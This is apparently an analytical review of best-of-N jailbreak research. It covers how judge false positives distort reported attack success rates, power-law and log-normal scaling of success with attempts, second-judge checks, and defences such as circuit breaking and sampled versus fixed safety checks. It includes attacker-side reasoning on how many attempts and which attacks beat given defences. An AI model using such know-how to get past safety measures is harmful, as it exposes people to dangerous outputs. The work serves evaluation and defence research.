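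The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although one passage gives 6,442. More importantly, the paper lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages must be swapped. The harmful answers were probably the 22%, because the paper also reports that the number of answers fell as the ratings went from harmless to harmful. If so, nearly four out of five of the flags that people checked were false.

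That would be far below StrongREJECT's precision in ordinary tests, but it could happen without the judge getting any worse. In Mu's test on JailMeter-Eva, where 22% of the answers were harmful, a prompted version of StrongREJECT had a precision of 81%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 13% in a search where 1% of answers are harmful. The researchers attribute the drop to unusual answers from particular attacks and models. Those may well contribute, but the rarity of real successes could cause much of the drop by itself.

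Multiplying the success rate by precision is also only a rough correction. It works if each search stops at its first flag and precision is measured on those first flags. If an attack collects several flagged answers to a request, it needs only one of them to be genuine. With a precision of 22%, ten independent flags would include at least one genuine answer 92% of the time. Flags on the same request aren't independent, though, because all ten are false if the target never genuinely answers it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* applied a precision correction and found that it often lowered the success rate of repeated sampling less than that of the single-answer baseline, because most runs contained several harmful answers.

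The title's claim comes from a different part of the audit. The researchers tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For example, among answers to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

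But people had labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals, which make up most of a search and which nearly every judge gets right. If 960 of 1,000 answers are obvious refusals and 40 are flagged, half of them correctly, a judge that gets every refusal right but only 55% of the flagged answers is 98% accurate overall. The coin-flip result is therefore consistent with the high agreement with people that other studies found, because it covers only the hardest answers, after another judge has removed the easy ones. The line between harmful and harmless was also fine in places. An answer with incomplete information could be a 2, while one with some relevant information and incomplete instructions was a 3.

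The selection makes the title too broad, but it makes the result more relevant to long searches. The flagged answers determine the published success rate, and a second judge added to check the first would receive the same kind of answer.

People confirmed the successes in the 2024 study, so best-of-N clearly can get real answers from some models. But the audit undermines the success rate of a best-of-N run that people haven't checked, especially when it is compared with the rates of attacks that make fewer attempts and so give the judge fewer chances to err.

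### The evaluator's loss and the attacker's

False flags harm someone who publishes a success rate much more than someone who wants a harmful answer. The evaluator's number is wrong. An attacker can read the flagged answer, see that it is useless, discard it and let the search continue. The number of false flags an attacker must read for each genuine one is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pr}$$

For the request with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt, the judge wrongly flags about 11 answers for each one it flags correctly. The attacker makes around 11,000 attempts on average and reads 12 answers, which takes 12 minutes at a minute each. Without a judge, the attacker would need only about 10,000 attempts on average, but reading every answer would take about 167 hours. A judge that is wrong about eleven flags in twelve is therefore still very useful to an attacker, even though it would make a safety evaluation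 worthless.

With the judge that Timm and colleagues measured, however, the same request would require reading about 300 false flags, or five hours' work. An attacker also doesn't know p in advance. If the target model never complies, the judge will keep producing false flags, and the attacker can't tell from them that the search is hopeless.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a useless answer. A restated request or a page of gibberish is easy to discard, but someone without the relevant expertise may not notice a serious mistake in fluent technical instructions, and is then in much the same position as the evaluator who doesn't check. Acting on the first flag makes sense only if the expected gain from a real answer outweighs the expected loss from a false one. When 8% of first flags are genuine, the gain from a real answer has to be more than 11 times the loss from a false one.

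Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off for code. They gave each correct accepted program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and subtracted nothing for computing. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaking, although their numbers don't, because the success rates and penalties are different. It implies that long searches mainly benefit people who can check the results.

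This difference also means that an unchecked success rate can overstate the risk by counting requests that nobody could get answered, while a checked rate can understate it by leaving out requests that an attacker would have got answered by discarding the false flag and continuing. To measure what a capable attacker can do, an evaluator has to resume the search after a false flag, as the attacker would.

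### When a second judge helps

The obvious remedy is to have a second judge check each flag and to continue the search if that judge disagrees. The second judge checks only flagged answers, about one in 900 attempts in the example, so even a slow and expensive judge is practical. Checking 12 flags with Wu and colleagues' SEAV, for instance, would cost less than $3.

The benefit of a second judge depends on how often it accepts the answers that fooled the first. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated and each wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, both would wrongly flag the same answer only one time in a million. The table shows the effect on the one-in-10,000 request if the second judge accepts 90% of the genuine flags.

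| Share of the first judge's false flags that the second accepts | Flags accepted by both that are genuine | False flags per genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unrelated errors) | 99% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 14% | 6 |
| 90% | 8% | 11 |

In the last row, the second judge accepts false and genuine flags equally often, so it doesn't raise the share of flags that are genuine. It would have to reject about 92% of the first judge's false flags for even half of the final flags to be genuine.

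The audit suggests that existing judges are nearer the bottom of this table than the top. Its four judges could barely separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes. For some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and their average scores didn't clearly match human ratings. If their errors were unrelated, each judge's accuracy should have stayed at its usual 50-odd percent when the other three were all wrong. Instead, it fell to 17% for one judge and 30% for another.

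Judges that are simply too lenient would also produce that fall, so it doesn't prove that particular answers fool all the judges in the same way. Suppose four judges each accept 80% of these answers at random. On a set split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, each would be right half the time. But whenever three of them were wrong, the answer would almost certainly be harmless, and the fourth would be right only about 20% of the time. The distinction matters less when choosing a second judge, because a judge that accepts most of the answers it is given won't filter out false flags, whatever the reason.

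Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested whether judges that grade answers to reasoning problems would accept answers with no content. GPT-4o accepted an answer consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 also accepted some near-empty answers. These exact errors are unlikely on harmful requests, where there is no reference solution to compare a near-empty answer with, but they show that leading models can share a weakness that no person would have.

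A rule that rejects very short answers would catch all of those cases. Hughes and colleagues' length rule is crude, but it fails for different reasons than a language model does, so it can complement a model judge better than a second model would. The same is true of a check that doesn't assess harm, like the exact match with a book's text that Ahmed and colleagues used to stop their searches.

Asking the same judge again is the weakest option because it removes only the errors that change from one reading to the next, and a judge at temperature 0 makes hardly any of those. A panel can also include a judge that confirms nearly every flag, as the Fable 5 red team's earlier panel did. Testing a second judge on a random sample of answers wouldn't reveal this, because most would be refusals that any judge gets right. The test has to use the first judge's flags, with people deciding which are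 genuine.

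## Why does success rise roughly as a power law with the number of attempts?

In a best-of-N search, the success rate keeps rising over thousands of attempts, but more and more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found a simple formula that fits the rise:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

The left side, −log(ASR), is zero when the attack succeeds on every request. When the success rate is high, it is close to the share of requests on which the attack still fails. At a success rate of 90%, for example, it is 0.105. The formula is a power law because −log(ASR) is proportional to a fixed power of N. Multiplying N by ten always divides −log(ASR) by 10^b, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If b is 0.3, 10^b is about 2, so at high success rates each halving of the share of requests that still fail takes about ten times as many attempts.

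The published success rates for text allow a rough check of the power law. The table shows the factor by which −log(ASR) shrank with each tenfold increase in attempts. Under an exact power law, the two columns would be the same.

| Target model | From 100 to 1,000 attempts | From 1,000 to 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.6 | 1.9 |
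| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini models come close to a power law. The rise in success sped up slightly for the two GPT models, and Hughes and colleagues also note that results for GPT-4o were somewhat better than a power law predicts. The rise slowed down for Claude 3 Opus, which they attribute to the reclassified false positives. The value of b was similar across many of the models, while a varied a lot.

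The researchers also fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). The forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high.

### Each request follows an exponential

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a power law is surprising. If every attempt at a single request has the same chance of success p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. With p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, a drop by a factor of more than 8,000. Under a power law with b = 0.3, it would drop by a factor of two over the same range.

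Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the best-of-N data and on 128 mathematics problems that a family of small open models had attempted repeatedly. The failure rate fell exponentially on each request or problem, and the power law appeared only in the average across them.

The averages behave differently because some requests are far harder than others. For example, three invented requests might succeed once in 10, once in 100 and once in 1,000 attempts. The table shows the chance that each is still unanswered after a given number of attempts.

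| Attempts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Each request's chance of remaining unanswered falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so a hundredfold increase takes it from probably unanswered to almost certainly answered. The average chance across all requests falls much more slowly, because harder requests remain after easier ones are answered. Once even the hardest request is likely to have been answered, the average falls exponentially too.

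Three requests are too few to produce a power law. A power law needs many requests, and the share of them harder than a given level must shrink by the same factor with each tenfold increase in difficulty. Suppose half the requests in a large test set succeed about once in 10 attempts, a quarter once in 100, an eighth once in 1,000, and so on. Once the number of attempts is large, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests still unanswered. This is a power law with b = 0.30, close to the measured curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

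The general argument is short. Let g(p) describe how common requests with each chance of success are. The share still unanswered after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N:

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N g(p)\,dp$$

When N is large, only requests with a tiny p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−pN). If g(p) is close to c·p^(b−1) for small p, then

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-pN}\, c\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

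Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers, and Γ(b) is a constant. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives this derivation in a few lines. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, success can follow a power law in N only if the chances near zero have this form. The exponent b therefore depends only on the hardest requests. Adding a hundred trivial requests to a test set would raise the success rate at every N without changing b.

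The theory also accounts for an exception. The attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests. However, Hughes and colleagues report a 94% success rate against their unprotected 8-billion-parameter Llama after people checked the flagged answers. The claim that the attack succeeded on every request probably rests on the automated judge's unchecked verdicts, in which case false positives may have helped to remove the tail.

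### Where the spread in difficulty comes from

Some of the spread in difficulty seems to come from the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each target model by how many attempts the search had needed, with requests that never succeeded tied for last. The rank correlation between models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that was hard on one company's model tended to be hard on another's.

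The real agreement is probably stronger, because a single search is a noisy measure of difficulty. For a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, about one search in twenty stops within five attempts and another one in twenty runs past 300. The number of attempts matched less closely between models than the rank order did.

The outlier was a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal state when it begins to produce something harmful. The ranking of requests by difficulty for this model correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rankings for the other models. The defence must have changed which requests were hard, since making them all harder by the same factor would have left the order unchanged.

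None of this explains why the spread has the particular shape that gives a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build benchmarks deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern than a messy one. If they are right, a power law found on HarmBench may not hold on other benchmarks, and is even less certain to hold for the requests that real attackers care about.

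### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

Feng and colleagues turned the same idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). When α is below 1, requests pile up near zero, and a larger β makes high chances rarer. With this choice, the integral has an exact solution:

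$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

For a single attempt, this gives a success rate of α/(α + β). For many attempts, the second fraction approaches N^(−α), so

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

and α plays the part of b.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, one attempt per request succeeds on 9% of requests. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, so the large-N formula gives a success rate of 73% after 100 attempts, 89% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unanswered share by 2.5, from 27% to 11% to 4%. In this distribution, 12% of requests have a chance of success per attempt below one in 1,000, and 5% have a chance below one in 10,000, so the requests left after N attempts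 are roughly those with a chance below 1/N. The approximation fails for very small N (at N = 1 it gives a negative success rate), but by 100 attempts it is within half a percentage point of the exact value.

Success rises slowly when α is small. A tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unanswered share by a factor of 1.6 when α is 0.2, and by a factor of 6.3 when α is 0.8. Feng and colleagues say in one passage that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

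To make a forecast, they send n attempts at every request and find the α and β that best explain the numbers of successes. They then extend the curve from the success rate they measured at n:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The forecasting method was tested on 159 HarmBench requests, with every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed share of successes as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points.

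The simpler method fails on the requests that matter most, because it estimates a zero chance of success for any request that had no successes in 100 attempts, although the true chance could easily be one in 500. The Beta distribution instead assigns such requests small chances, based on the pattern among the others. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the simpler method predicted a success rate of 77%, the Beta method predicted 89%, and the measured rate was 93%.

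Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already fitted the same kind of model and compared it with fitting a straight line to points on logarithmic axes. Those points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much less certain than others. The true curve may also not be straight yet at small N. With a total budget of 10,000 attempts, or roughly 50 to 100 per request, straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100%. Hughes and colleagues fitted their lines to 1,000 attempts per request, which is probably one reason their forecasts were much better.

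A model of the whole curve also shows when the ranking of two attacks depends on N. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, an attack in which a specially trained model writes an ending for each request. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request; the fitted values imply success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random changes. Random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they led by 93% to 75%. ADV-LLM's α was 0.16, against 0.37 for random changes. It succeeds quickly on many requests but has almost no chance on more of them than random changes do, so someone planning a long search would pick the weaker attack if they compared only single attempts.

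The exponent α also depends on the judge, even for the same target model. For random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, α was 0.81 with HarmBench's classifier as the judge and 0.54 with a prompted GPT-4.1-mini. A tenfold increase in attempts would divide the unanswered share by 6.5 under the first judge and by 3.5 under the second.

### Does the exponent stay constant?

Nine of the twelve fits passed Feng and colleagues' tests of whether the data were consistent with a Beta distribution. Passing doesn't mean that the distribution accurately describes the hardest requests, since the 159 requests include very few of them. Nine of the twelve forecasts in the main comparison were too low, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts had erred in the same direction. A curve that gradually steepens would produce this pattern.

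Biroli argues that the curve steepens and has no fixed exponent. In this theory, requests' chances of success roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Very hard requests are then rarer than in a Beta distribution. Suppose the median request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Half of the requests then have a chance below one in 1,000, 16% below one in 10,000, 2.3% below one in 100,000 and 0.13% below one in a million. Each tenfold drop in the chance divides the share of requests by a larger factor, first 3, then 7, then 17. With a Beta distribution, the factor would stay about the same.

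To test this, Biroli sent two small Qwen models 10,000 altered inputs for each of 400 harmful requests and measured how steeply the share of requests still unanswered was falling at each number of attempts, N. This local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

The low starting value isn't evidence against a power law. Almost every request is unanswered at first, so the unanswered share has to fall slowly whatever the distribution. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the local exponent is also only about 0.14 at two attempts, but it then levels off at 0.4, whereas Biroli's exponent kept climbing.

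Biroli's log-normal version also forecasts better than the Beta version. When the curves were fitted to at most 100 altered inputs per request and extended to 10,000, the log-normal version misjudged the unanswered share by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta version by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and about 2 on the larger one. The log-normal version still did better when Biroli used a stricter judge or required two judges to agree. Its advantage doesn't come from having more numbers to adjust, because only two combinations of the theory's five numbers matter when each input gets a single answer.

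It is less clear whether this carries over to larger models. Biroli's main experiments added noise inside the model, which someone attacking a commercial service can't do. In Hughes and colleagues' results, the curves for the Claude and Gemini models don't steepen between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The late reclassification of flagged answers flattened those curves, so they don't refute Biroli. A log-normal distribution with a very wide spread also steepens so slowly that it looks like a power law over a hundredfold range. The choice between the two distributions makes little difference to a forecast at ten times the measured number of attempts, but at a hundred times it can easily double the estimated share of requests that remain unanswered.

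### Can the rise turn exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more dramatic departure. They drew repeated answers to harmful requests from several Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral-7B as the judge. Some requests were unaltered and others carried text written by one of two optimising attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. Without an attack, the unanswered share fell slowly, as a power law. Under attack, it could fall much faster, and they describe this with an extra exponential factor:

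$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

Their explanation concerns the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, there are always harder ones left, so μ is zero and the power law continues. A strong attack may instead raise the chance of a harmful answer to at least m on every request, including the safest. The chance of N failures in a row is then at most (1 − m)^N, so the curve must eventually fall exponentially, with μ close to m when m is small.

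Halder and colleagues support this with measurements of individual requests on Llama-3.2-3B, where the attack moved the safest end of the distribution. On a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, success still followed a power law under attack. They also derive both kinds of curve from a simplified physical model of text generation, in which an attack shifts probability towards clusters of unsafe outputs. If they are right, developers could learn from the shape of the curve, because a curve that turns exponential would mean that the attack has left no request almost completely safe.

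Biroli also saw the curve turn exponential but attributes this to the size of the test set. Once N is large enough that only the hardest request in the set is likely to remain, the average follows that request's exponential, as in the three-request example. A larger set would usually contain a harder request and so turn later. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until only its hardest request was likely to remain, and larger subsets turned later.

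In both accounts, the curve turns when N passes about one divided by the smallest chance of success. They differ on whether a larger test set would contain requests with still smaller chances. The contrast between attacked and unattacked models doesn't settle this, because an attack that makes every request easier also reduces the number of attempts needed for the hardest request in a finite set. A curve that would have turned after a million attempts might then turn after a thousand. But Biroli's result doesn't rule out a real minimum chance of success either, because it comes from random noise, and a string optimised to cause harmful answers could plausibly affect every request.

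The success rate at which the curve turns exponential would help tell the explanations apart. In a set of 400 requests, the finite-set effect can't dominate until about one request is left unanswered, when the success rate is already above 99%. If many requests share the same minimum chance of success, the curve can turn exponential while much of the set is still unanswered. Repeating the optimised attacks on increasingly large sets would test the explanations more directly.

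The mathematical form also depends on what researchers measure. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a saturating exponential to success as a function of the attacker's computing effort, not the number of attempts, so its curve isn't directly comparable with these.

### What false positives do to the curve

All of these curves depend on a judge's verdicts, and a judge that sometimes flags harmless answers changes their shape. We can deduce the size of the effect from the same mathematics if we assume that the judge has the same recall r and false positive rate f on every request.

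An attempt gets flagged with probability pr + (1 − p)f, which equals f + p(r − f). However small p is, this can't be lower than f. The chance of no flag in one attempt splits into two factors:

$$1 - f - p(r-f) = (1-f)(1-p'), \qquad p' = p\,\frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

If the judge catches every harmful answer, p′ is equal to p, and otherwise it is somewhat smaller. Over N attempts and a whole set of requests, the share without any flag is

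$$1-\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}}\text{@}N = (1-f)^N \times E\left[(1-p')^N\right]$$

where E is the average over the requests. The second factor is the curve that a judge without false positives would give. The first is about e^(−fN) and has nothing to do with the target model. If the real curve is a power law, the reported one is

$$1-\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}}\text{@}N \approx C\,N^{-b}\,e^{-fN}$$

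This is the form that Halder and colleagues fitted, with the judge's false positive rate in the place of μ.

The table applies it to the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, for a judge that catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones.

| Attempts per request | Real success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.99% |

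The error is small enough to overlook after 100 attempts, but after 1,000 the reported share of unanswered requests is little more than a third of the real one. The local exponent of the reported curve, b + fN, grows steadily with the number of attempts. At 400 attempts, the judge's errors contribute as much to the slope as the target model does, and beyond 1/f, or 1,000 attempts, they dominate. A researcher with only the reported rates could mistake the early part of the curve for a drifting exponent and the later part for a minimum chance of success.

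Biroli's data suggest that this happens in practice. Two judges labelled the same answers from the same model, and people then read a sample. They agreed with 79% of the flags from HarmBench's classifier but only 14% of those from the more lenient judge, Granite Guardian. With Granite's labels, the curve turned exponential at around 100 attempts, while with the HarmBench classifier's labels it hadn't turned by 10,000. Since the answers were the same, Granite's leniency must account for much of the early turn. Neither curve is the true one, because people also found about 3% of the answers that neither judge had flagged to be harmful.

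The same figures don't fit a single false positive rate across all requests. Granite flagged 4.4% of answers, and if 86% of those flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged about 3.8% of all answers. If those errors were spread evenly, the curve would turn at around 26 attempts rather than 100. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 0.06% of answers, which would turn the curve at about 1,600 attempts, yet it had not turned by 10,000. The false flags must be concentrated on some requests, and when the curve turns depends on the requests with the lowest false positive rates, not on the average rate.

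A judge whose error rate varies across requests can produce a power law by itself. Suppose the target model never answers a request. The chance that the judge flags an attempt as a success is then its false positive rate on that request. If those rates vary widely and enough of them are close to zero, averaging over the requests gives a power law for the same reason as before. A straight line on logarithmic axes therefore isn't evidence that the successes are real.

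Judge errors might also explain part of Halder and colleagues' result. Text from an optimising attack is often close to gibberish and can draw strange answers, which a judge may misclassify more often than plain refusals. The false positive rate would then rise only under attack, and so would μ. Both would rise less for a stronger model that answered more coherently. Researchers could test this by reading the flagged answers to the hardest requests, where false flags should be most common.

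False positives can also hide a real limit on the success rate. Feng and colleagues describe a version of their model in which some share of requests can never succeed, so the real curve levels off below 100%. If the judge has some chance of a false positive on every request, the reported curve still rises to 100%.

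## What besides the judge limits the gain from more attempts?

Even with a perfect judge, a long search wouldn't succeed on every request. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives a success probability near 1 for large N only if p is above zero, and it applies only if the attempts are independent and nothing stops the attacker first.

### Repeated attempts that are not distinct

An exact repeat of an attempt adds no new chance of success. After Zhang and colleagues found such repeats in one of their experiments, they checked all 95 sets of best-of-N results they had stored. Six of the 18 sets in that round had the same problem, as did some from three earlier rounds. The success rates per attempt in the affected sets were still valid, but the figures for 100 attempts reflected tiny numerical differences on the server rather than an attacker's search.

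Counting duplicate attempts as independent can greatly overstate the chance of success. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed is 63%. If only 100 of them are distinct and the rest are exact copies with the same outcome, the chance is under 10%.

The researchers now divide the median number of different answers per request by N. In their corrected main experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1. A much lower value may indicate a fault, but it can also occur when a filter blocks every attempt and returns the same canned refusal each time. A value near 1 doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, since a model at temperature 1 can word the same refusal in many ways.

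Even different inputs may not give an attack separate chances to succeed. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of altering requests, each producing about 100 different versions per request. Against one filter, the first method got 93 of 100 requests through and the second got 67. Against another filter, the first got 53 through and the second got 86. The number of different inputs doesn't show whether the variation affects the defence's decision, which is what matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, similarly warns that near-duplicates, independent alterations and adaptive attacks give different curves even when N is the same.

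### Requests that may be out of reach

If a request fails N times in a row, its chance of success is probably small, but the failures can't show that it is zero. The largest chance that is still reasonably compatible with N independent failures comes from setting the probability of such a run to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 failures, p is below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 10,000, it is below about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. The bound never reaches zero. A request with a one in a million chance of success per attempt would fail all 10,000 attempts 99% of the time, so a search of that length can hardly distinguish it from an impossible one.

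Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request, though they say this needs testing at much larger N. They could technically be right about a model without filters, because every token, and so every answer, has some chance if the software samples from the model's full set of probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues likewise suggest that ordinary safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. But many services never pick the least likely tokens, and a one-in-a-trillion chance is effectively zero for anyone paying for attempts.

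The rule of three also applies only to more attempts of the same kind. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a case with 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the next one's chance of success would be below about one in 2,000. As the post points out, the failures don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

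Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the share of impossible requests from the shape of the curve by adding that share to Feng and colleagues' Beta model. For one attack on a protected model, the fitted curve gave a success rate of 55% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, a pattern that a single Beta distribution couldn't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about searches longer than 100 attempts.

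### Defences that lower or flatten the curve

If a defence makes every attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker running a long search can cancel it out by making about ten times as many attempts, provided that the chances were small to begin with. The defence looks more effective in a test with one attempt per request. In the power law −log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b), such a defence raises a and leaves b unchanged.

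To lower b, the defence has to make the hardest requests harder by a larger factor than the rest. Lowering b helps the defence much more. At high success rates, halving the share of unanswered requests takes about ten times as many attempts when b is 0.3 and about a hundred times as many when b is 0.15.

The 2024 best-of-N study provides some evidence of both effects. After 10,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers to 52% of requests from a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breaking, compared with 94% from a similar unprotected model. They reached 67% on Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences.

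One of the researchers later commented that circuit breaking had lowered the curve and also changed its slope a bit, and expected filters on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly. Training a model on examples of a different attack had lowered that attack's curve without changing its slope. The slope comparison for circuit breaking is shaky because the reclassified false positives had artificially flattened the unprotected Llama's curve. Circuit breaking also changed which requests were hard, which is better evidence that it did more than shift the curve.

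*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports larger reductions from newer training methods. On Llama 2-7B, 7,200 best-of-N attempts got 98% of requests answered when the model had no extra protection and 14% when it had the paper's own method. On Gemma 2-2B, the method cut the rate from 82% to 12%, but an existing method cut it further, to 8%.

The success rates at intermediate budgets suggest a change in slope too. With CAT, another of the existing methods, the success rate on Llama 2-7B rose from 17.3% after 1,200 attempts to only 22.0% after 7,200. Under a power law with b = 0.3, it would have reached about 36%.

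The flat ends of these curves may not be ceilings, however. The RT method's rate was 58% at both 6,000 and 7,200 attempts. The final percentages fit a test set of 50 requests, which would leave 21 unanswered. If those 21 had followed a power law with b = 0.3, the last 1,200 attempts would have added only about one success, so finding none isn't surprising.

Other defences mainly make a successful attack less reliable. SemanticSmooth paraphrases each request five times and takes a majority vote over the answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested it against one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the defence cut the share of successful attempts from 50% to 33%. But the number of requests that got a harmful answer within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93, even though the set-up favoured the defence. On Gemma-2-9B, the same defence reduced that number from 97 to 54, so results for one model may not hold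 for another.

### Sampled and fixed safety checks

Many systems check a request before answering it. If a language model makes that check with random sampling, each attempt gets a new verdict, and the attacker needs the check to fail only once. A separate check without random sampling always gives the same verdict on the same input.

Suppose a check lets through 1% of harmful attempts, and the target model answers half of those that pass, so an average of 0.5% of attempts get a harmful answer. If the check decides independently each time, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts at a request succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. If the check instead always passes the same 1% of requests and blocks the rest, the share of requests that succeed never exceeds 1%, however often the attacker resends them.

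Zhang and colleagues measured this difference with two published defences. SAGE has the target model assess the request and answer it in a single response, so the verdict is sampled along with the answer. SelfDefend gets its verdict from a separate model running at temperature 0. The researchers sent each of 100 requests 100 times in a fixed form, first with the target at temperature 1 and then at 0. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful answer.

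| Target model | No defence: temperature 1 → 0 | SAGE: temperature 1 → 0 | SelfDefend: temperature 1 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Without random sampling, SAGE lost far fewer requests, while SelfDefend's results mostly changed about as much as those of the unprotected models. The difference between the two defences was larger than chance would explain on the three smaller models, but it was unclear whether this was also true on the 70-billion-parameter model.

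Changing the target's temperature can't affect a verdict from another model, so one could object that this is true by definition. The researchers reply that the definition doesn't determine the size of the effect. Removing sampling cut SAGE's losses by a much larger proportion than those of the unprotected models, so most of what an attacker gained from resending a request seems to have come from new verdicts and not just new answers. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the verdicts, however, because changing the temperature also affects how willing the target is to comply.

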